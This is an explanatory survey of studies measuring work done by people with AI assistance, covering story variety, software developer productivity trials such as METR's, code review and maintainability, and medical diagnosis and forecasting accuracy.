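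Using an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, Li and colleagues found a much larger difference between stories written entirely by people and stories written entirely by AI. The AI's stories scored higher for creativity (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.35) but lower for variety (0.19, compared with 0.53). In two AI stories written from the same prompt, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

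Newer models working alone still seem to have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted online and found that the models' plots were consistently more alike. Telling the models what to avoid or increasing the randomness of their word choices made little difference.

More detailed prompts may make AI texts more varied. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), giving the AI a detailed prompt with an individual author's biography reduced the average similarity of its stories from 0.68 to 0.58. Within each genre, the AI's texts were more varied on average than the human ones. The amount of variety lost depends on the prompts and on the human texts used for comparison, so a study should describe both.

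Embedding-based scores can also rise when only the wording is new. When AI agents revised their own stories, measured variety rose slightly, but Li and colleagues found that the agents were mostly paraphrasing and adding detail while the plots stayed the same. Another approach is to count ideas directly. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

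### Changing the form of help

Results for one way of writing with AI may not hold for another. A tool can suggest the next sentence or a whole paragraph, for example. Summarising earlier research, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, report that paragraph suggestions may improve quality but leave writers feeling that the text is less their own. If people accept most of the suggested paragraphs, the joint score will largely reflect the AI's own ability, so studies of paragraph suggestions particularly need a score for the AI working alone.

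The AI can also comment on a draft instead of supplying text. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) asked 22 students to revise essays in Microsoft Word with help from GPT-4o, which came either through an ordinary chat window or as short comments attached to specific passages, like a human reviewer's. Every student used both kinds of help, in random order, and had eight minutes for each essay. They corrected grammar and wording on one essay and worked on structure and argument on another.

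| | Chat window | Attached comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, grammar and wording | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure and argument | 186 | 69 |
| Share of essay changed, grammar and wording | 22.5% | 6.8% |

Students using the chat window often pasted in long rewritten passages, which changed sentences that had nothing wrong with them. When the task was to improve structure, the share of the essay that changed did not differ significantly between chat and comments. Students rated the mental demand of using the comments at 81, compared with 52 for chat.

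Lou and colleagues conclude that the quality of the revisions was comparable, but they report no quality scores. Less pasting could mean students thought harder about each change, or that they ran out of time to make useful ones. All the essays started at level three on the rubric for the ACT, an American college admissions test, so blind raters could have scored the revised essays on the same scale to find out.

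A person and an AI can also divide the work by stage. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had people either plan the story, write the first draft, review the drafts or revise them, while the AI did the other stages. The variety of the final stories was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they reviewed. Reviewers had little influence because the AI decided what to do with their comments. Human plans kept more of their variety through the AI's later revisions than human drafts did.

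Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning, arguing that this adds variety while keeping the AI's level of creativity. The gain in variety is clear, but the evidence on creativity is weaker. Average creativity ratings ranged from 4.54 when people revised to 5.33 when they reviewed, but none of the differences between the four roles was statistically significant, with only about 24 complete sets of drafts for each. The best role also depends on what the stories are for. Li and colleagues calculate that reviewing is best if variety gets less than about 20% of the weight and creativity gets the rest, planning if variety gets between 20% and 50%, and revising if it gets more.

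## Measuring software written with AI

Software is easier to check than a story, because anyone can run it and see whether it works. But working code may have taken too long to write, may contain a fault nobody tested for, or may be so tangled that the next developer has to rewrite it. Researchers have mainly measured six outcomes, and an AI assistant can improve one while making another worse.

Some of these outcomes depend on how teams handle changes. A developer usually submits finished work as a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for a colleague to review. Once the colleague approves them, the developer merges them into the shared codebase.

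| Outcome | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Whether the author finishes a given job sooner | Reviewers' time, later repairs, whether the job was worth doing |
| Tasks or merged changes per week | How much work gets through | Changes in the size, difficulty or value of each item |
| Tests passed | Whether the code does what the tests check | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
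| Review effort | How much work falls on colleagues | Whether less review means better code or less careful reviewers |
| Defects | Faults that somebody has found | Faults that nobody has found yet |
| Ease of later change | Whether another developer can build on the code | Whether the code was worth writing in the first place |

Tests are quick to score because a computer runs them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which developers built a very basic web server to satisfy tests they could see. AI gave them a 56% speedup. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is very different from this task, and that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. In their early evidence from real projects, coding agents (AI systems that edit files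 and run commands with little supervision) could often write the core of a change, but tended to leave out documentation or important tests, or to depart from the project's required style.

### METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that measured time per task. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were demanding and averaged over a million lines of code.

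Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after review. Because they had defined the jobs before the coin flip, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting a job into several smaller ones afterward.

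The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference in average time was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate is adjusted for that.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by about 19%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long jobs from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time they took.

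The screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five:

- developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help
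- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked

With only 16 developers, the trial can't show how much each of these mattered. Most of them would apply less to someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups in those situations. The trial also counts the time a developer spends responding to a review but not the time a colleague spends writing it.

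### The second trial

METR started again in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable measure of AI's effect on developers' productivity.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
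|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the missing developers and tasks were a bigger problem. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

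In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two, saving 45% overall. If the developer withholds the second five from the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they tended to give up on the longest ones, the average time for tasks finished without AI would be too short, which would again make AI look less helpful. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the trial, discusses a speedup of 6% for the whole sample and reaches about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high estimate.

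Timekeeping had also become harder. Developers would often start another task while an agent worked on the first. If a developer works on two tasks during the same hour and records an hour for each, the log shows two hours of work instead of one. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the times with and without AI don't measure the same work.

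METR believes that developers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the trial very weak evidence about how much more. It listed six other approaches. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but fewer people would sign up, and the trial would need more participants. Giving everyone the same fixed task would remove that choice altogether, but the work would be less realistic. The other three approaches, which don't involve a randomised comparison of people, are studying records of ordinary work, asking developers better survey questions, and testing agents by themselves.

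### What METR tried next

METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff, who had used the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent.

METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, but most were too high, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against. People also use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a nicer chart or an internal tool, and the hours saved on those tasks overstate their value.

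The ratios cover only the work that people gave to the agent. METR's example is a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a gain of 2.5 times. This assumes there are 16 hours of useful coding to do. If the job needed only four hours of coding at normal speed and four of meetings, AI would shorten the day from eight hours to five, a gain of 1.6 times.

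The staff member with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR suspects that its trials, which assigned tasks one by one, may have understated what people can do with several agents running at once.

Questionnaires are the cheapest method. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. Given how wrong the developers in the first trial were, neither figure can replace a measurement.

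METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is the most recent attempt, a pilot from the end of November in which everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. METR counted active human time, so what the agent does while the person is away matters less.

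Nobody has to work without AI in this design, so it avoids the recruitment problem but can't show augmentation. It also covers only one task, whose result is unusually easy to score.

### Counting code and merged changes

Field studies usually count output instead of timing tasks, since companies already have the records. Lines of code are the easiest output to count but probably the worst measure to use. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at the ten developers in the first trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI allowed. They wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI.

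Kwa's interest was in a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To estimate what this meant for research, Kwa used a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was one half and AI did not help with the rest of their work, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But if the new code is 1.83 times as long for the same functionality, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the increase in research falls to about 2.1 times. It would fall further if much of the code was barely useful. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

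Completed tasks are a better unit. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work* (2026), combined randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies and found that developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The sample was far larger than METR's, and the developers were doing ordinary company work. But the tasks weren't fixed in advance. Becker and colleagues point out that in studies of this kind, developers with AI may split the same work into more pull requests, which raises the count without raising output.

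The two results can both be right. METR's developers were experts working in old and complicated codebases, while many people at a company are not experts and don't work in such codebases. The results also came from different tools and different measures.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a large Microsoft study, followed engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. It used the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April.

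Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the adopters may have differed in ways that the prediction missed. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, which is reassuring. They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. Some of that difference must be because engineers do less coding, with or without an agent, in weeks full of meetings.

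Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for years, so the 24% is what agents added on top of older AI tools rather than the full effect of using AI. The researchers also note that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software firm that went further and made the count a target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

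People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like that gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of the doubling that came from AI is less certain. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, using colleagues' output in the same months to remove company-wide trends. This gave a gain of about 1.5 times at the usage levels of April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other statistical methods gave average adoption effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. Adopting AI also raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where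 the gain could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

### From the developer to the team

At the same firm, a count of merged changes would miss a decline in human review. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

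AI can speed up individual developers without increasing the number of changes their team completes. Suppose eight developers write code and two review it, each for 30 hours a week. A change takes eight hours to write and two to review, so the team writes and reviews 30 changes a week. If AI cuts the writing time to six hours, the writers produce 40 changes a week, a third more than before, but the reviewers can still review only 30, so the queue grows by ten every week.

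If AI-assisted changes also take three hours to review instead of two, the team merges only 20 a week, a third fewer than it did without AI, even though every writer is a third faster.

The team could fix much of this by moving people. Each change now takes nine hours in total, so 300 hours split in the right proportion would yield 33 changes, 11% more than at the start. Even then, the gain would be much smaller than a study of the writers alone would suggest.

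Something like this seems to happen in practice. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. But the number of issues resolved, meaning jobs finished and put into use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for revision. Chen and Stratton checked whether the issues had become bigger and found no sign that they had.

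MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar pattern in research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. A study that measured only coding activity would have overstated the gain in released software by up to six times.

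Evaluators can also measure what an organisation makes with its code, rather than the code itself. Such measures are closer to what the organisation wants, but they make AI's contribution harder to isolate. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried this at Anthropic by measuring how fast the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated progress on well-defined tasks to be about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

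### Defects and later changes

At the firm with the doubling target, the share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because developers have to notice a fault before they reverse a change, and people were looking less closely.

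Testing whether other people can change the code later requires a different experiment. One group of developers writes several programs with AI and several without. The researcher then randomly assigns these programs to a second group of developers, who add something new to them, and measures how long the work takes and how good the result is.

Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran a randomised test of this kind in 2025 and published it as *Echoes of AI* (2026). According to He and colleagues' summary, the test found no maintainability penalty when later developers worked on code that others had written with AI. This is the most direct evidence available, because it measures what the next developer can do rather than what the code looks like. But the programmers in such a test inherit one piece of work that a person wrote with an assistant, not a codebase that agents have been adding to for two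 years.

Evidence from whole projects is less encouraging. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that hadn't, using software that scans code for likely problems and scores how hard it is to follow. After adoption, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, even after adjusting for the amount of code.

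The gain in speed was less dependable. Projects with no earlier sign of AI tools made 36% more commits (saved sets of changes) after adopting agents. In projects that already used AI code editors, commits rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, while complexity still rose by 43%.

These findings don't contradict Borg and colleagues. A complexity score predicts that people will struggle with the code, and the experiment tested whether they did. The score may overstate the difficulty, particularly if the next developer also has an AI to explain the code. Or the difficulty may only appear once enough complicated code has accumulated. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a few of the differences between the two sets of projects began before the agents were introduced, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

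How a team sets up its agents may matter as well. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided projects from the same data by whether they kept files of shared instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, alongside the code. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 53% without such files and 27% with them. Teams that write down their standards are probably more careful in other ways, and the researchers present the result as a hypothesis. A trial could test it by giving the instructions to a random half of a company's projects and asking new developers to work on both halves a year later.

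## Scoring diagnoses, forecasts and data analyses made with AI

A diagnosis, forecast or data analysis ends in a conclusion, which can be wrong however well it is written. This should make such work easier to score than a story, although the right answer may take months to arrive, and experts never agree on some questions. ChatBench showed that people can get a question wrong even when they use an AI that gets it right by itself.

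### When there is a right answer

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that people get right. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors to diagnose difficult kidney cases, some of them with suggestions from GPT-5. Doctors who saw the suggestions had the right disease among their top three guesses 57.5% of the time, and as their first guess 51.5% of the time. Either rule is reasonable, but without a limit on the number of guesses, whoever listed the most diseases would usually score highest.

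A correct answer can come from a lucky guess, so some researchers grade the reasoning too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had physicians name three possible diagnoses for each case, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely and propose up to three next steps. Two graders who didn't know whether the physician had used AI marked each answer and discussed any large disagreements.

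The final diagnosis was worth only two of the 19 points, so a physician with the right diagnosis and incomplete notes could score lower than one who was thorough but wrong. Goh and colleagues also reported the accuracy of the final diagnosis separately, which is good practice with any rubric of this kind.

When no test can confirm the right answer, researchers compare answers with those of an expert panel, whose members must not have seen the AI's output. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online appointments in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had already seen the list, so the figure measures agreement with the AI rather than accuracy, and it would rise even if seeing the list led them to choose a wrong diagnosis.

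Disagreement within a panel also limits how high a score we can reasonably expect. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of how closely clinical trials resembled everyday care. Pairs of raters had scored each trial separately and then agreed on a shared rating. Individual raters matched the shared rating only about 75% of the time, even though they had helped to set it, so a joint human-AI score of 80% on a task like this may be very good.

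### Forecasts

For a quantity, such as next month's sales, the score is usually the average distance between the forecast and the result. For a probability, a common choice is the Brier score, which is the average of:

(forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives a product an 80% chance of launching on time and it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and people score best on average by stating the probability they believe.

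One event provides very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so a study needs many questions, preferably unrelated ones. A single surprise may decide the answers to ten questions about the same election. Everyone should forecast at the same time, because later forecasters have seen more news. The events should also still be in the future, because an AI's training data may include the outcomes of past events.

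Joint forecasts should also be compared with the simple average of the person's own forecast and the AI's. Suppose a manager forecasts that a shop will sell 110 coats, the AI forecasts 94, and the shop sells 100. The average of the two forecasts, 102, is closer than either one, so it would count as synergy even though the manager and the AI never worked together. If the manager spends an hour discussing the forecast with the AI, the result should be closer to 100 than that average to justify the hour.

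### When several answers are defensible

Two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data because one drops the extreme values and the other keeps them. Both choices may be defensible, whereas reading euros as dollars is a mistake, so it helps to score choices and mistakes separately.

A second analyst can check a data analysis for mistakes by rerunning it and confirming that each number follows from the data. To score the choice of method, researchers can ask several experts beforehand which methods they would accept, and give full credit for any of those methods. If the experts disagree about a method, its score can be the share of them who would accept it.

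*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* took this approach to questions about how to treat a patient, which often have no clear right answer. Experts built the scoring rubrics through a Delphi process, in which panel members give their views over several rounds until they largely agree. The trial randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, and those with GPT-4 scored higher.

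An analyst should also get credit for knowing how much a conclusion depends on the choices made in the analysis. Three choices with two options each make eight possible analyses. If six show that a policy worked and two don't, "it worked" is a worse answer than "it probably worked, but the result depends on how we treat missing data".

As with stories, individual scores can't show a loss of variety. If an AI steers every analyst to the same defensible method, the group may become less likely to notice that other methods give different answers. Comparing the spread of conclusions with and without AI can help detect this.

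### Doctors and the public with a strong AI

Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. They had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were all based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was two percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

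That last figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the unaided physicians runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined the prompt several times, while many of the physicians had hardly used a chatbot before. A rubric that gives no points for missing items may also favour an AI that completes every item over a physician who is short of time.

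Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might close the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test any of the explanations for the gap. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so, using the same type of cases and the same rubric. Its 70 clinicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which made its own assessment. It could then compare this with the clinician's assessment and comment on the differences.

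| Trial | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (reasoning score) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (reasoning score) | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (right disease in top three) | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's view first and 82% if they answered, saw the AI's view and then answered again, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in one place and 87% in another, neither significantly higher than the clinicians' scores with AI. The 75% score without AI is the average for the second group's first answers, not the score of a separate control group, so some of the gain may come from answering a second time.

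The kidney trial shows that this can matter. Within the AI group, accuracy rose 32 points, from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% after. But that final accuracy was only 20 points higher than that of the separate group who had no AI. Perhaps doctors who knew that help was coming put less effort into their first answers, though chance could also explain some of the difference.

Doctors gained a lot from GPT-5 in the 2026 study, unlike in Goh and colleagues' study, but they again did much worse than the model alone, with a synergy of about −20 points. The newer model may not be the main reason for the gain. Bentegeac and colleagues note that their control group had no other resources to consult, and that doctors in the AI group saw a fixed suggestion instead of having to question a chatbot. They also cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians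 who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The effect of the course can't be separated from the effect of the model in that trial.

Members of the public did worse in a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, imagined themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

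Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the three models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time on average, compared with about 43% for people with or without a model.

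These models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher by themselves, but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit.

### Where accuracy gets lost

In Bean and colleagues' study, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. People then named a relevant condition in their final answers about half as often as the models had in the conversations.

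The first loss came partly from people leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest other causes.

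But the models also lost some accuracy. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the person supplied more detail.

The second loss arose because people had no good way to tell which of the AI's suggestions were right, not because they ignored good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, hardly better than if they had picked from the AI's suggestions at random.

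Doctors should be better at recognising a correct AI suggestion, and the kidney trial tested this without prompting as a complication. In 178 responses, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these and left it wrong in 93. Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that physicians judge what an AI tells them by the reasoning they have already done.

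Accepting a wrong answer was much rarer. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5's answer matched the doctor's, so the risk when GPT-5 was wrong could be higher.

How often people accept wrong answers depends heavily on how often the AI gives them. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, who worked with or without GPT-4. The study appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). According to the working paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of a set of 18 product-development tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

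Other consultants did a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading unless the reader noticed certain details in the interviews. About 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. Graders still tended to rate the AI-assisted recommendations as better written and argued, so good writing could hide a mistake here too.

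The 19 points don't measure how often AI harms consulting work, because they come from a single task chosen to make the AI fail. But testing only the first 18 tasks would have missed the problem. A fair test should include cases that the AI gets wrong, in roughly the proportion that people meet them at work, and report those cases separately. Newer models would fail on different tasks, so researchers have to choose the cases again for each model.

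### Using disagreement as a warning

Woelfle and colleagues' study tested how well people and language models could check 112 systematic reviews (papers that pool earlier research) against PRISMA, a list of 27 things that such a paper should report. One person working alone matched the human consensus on 89% of items, and the language models matched it on 63% to 70%. The study is sometimes cited as a case where people and AI together do better than either alone. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, cite the combined accuracy of 89% to 96%.

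Woelfle and colleagues combined the models' ratings of the papers with ratings that people had made earlier, so nobody in the study worked with an AI. The joint accuracy covers only the items on which person and model agreed. The other 25% to 35% of items would go to a second person.

Suppose the first person and the AI agree on 65 of 100 items, and 96% of those shared answers, or about 62, match the consensus. If the first person's answers were used for the other 35, the total would be 89, exactly that person's own score, because that person also gave the agreed answers. The AI therefore can't improve the score unless somebody checks the disagreements.

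The method can still save a lot of work, because the second person would rate only 35 of the 100 items instead of all of them. If those second ratings led to the consensus answer every time, about 97 of the 100 items would end up with it. On the harder ratings of clinical trials, the person and the model disagreed on more than 70% of items, so the method would save little work there.

These figures are also biased in the human raters' favor, because the consensus came from those same raters. Where both had made the same mistake, the study would count a model as wrong for disagreeing with them. Any study that lets a pair set hard cases aside should report, along with the score, the share of cases set aside and the result once someone has dealt with them.

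### People who know they are watched

One experiment suggests that measuring people's work can change how they use AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as cats, clocks and trucks. After giving a first answer for each image, they saw a suggestion from an AI they knew was 85% accurate, and could switch to it. A human resources specialist would then score each worker, and the scores affected who was offered another job at double the pay.

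The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible did not choose more carefully when to switch. Almog simulated workers in the first group ignoring the same share of suggestions at random, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

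The workers all knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference either. Their worry seems to have been realistic. When some of them later rated other workers, with money at stake for predicting accuracy, they gave lower ratings to people who relied on the AI. Switching to the AI's answer three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

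Most studies of joint work record what people do with the AI, and participants usually know they are being recorded. If they think heavy use will look bad, they may use the AI less than they would in private, and the study will underestimate augmentation. In a company that rewards AI use, the bias could go the other way. Almog's experiment doesn't measure the effect of recording alone, because the system logged every worker's choices and the experiment varied only what the specialist could see of them.

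Researchers can tell participants exactly who will see the logs, and can keep the logs from anyone with power over the participants' careers. To measure how much observation matters in a particular workplace, they can copy Almog's design by showing managers the logs for a random half of the staff, with everyone's knowledge, and comparing the two halves' results.

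## Separating the person's skill from the assistant's

A company that compares two assistants by their average joint scores can pick the wrong one if different people used them. In this invented example, experienced staff mostly chose assistant A and new staff mostly chose assistant B:

| | Experienced staff | New staff | Average over 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 (80 jobs) | 60 (20 jobs) | 76 |
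| Assistant B | 85 (20 jobs) | 65 (80 jobs) | 69 |

Both groups did five points better with B, but A's average is seven points higher because it had the stronger users.

Less skilled workers sometimes choose to use AI more than skilled ones do. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba in which use of an AI tool fell from 39.3% among the customer service staff with the lowest past ratings to 18.3% among those with the highest. An average over the AI-assisted work would give extra weight to the weaker staff and make the tool look worse than it is.

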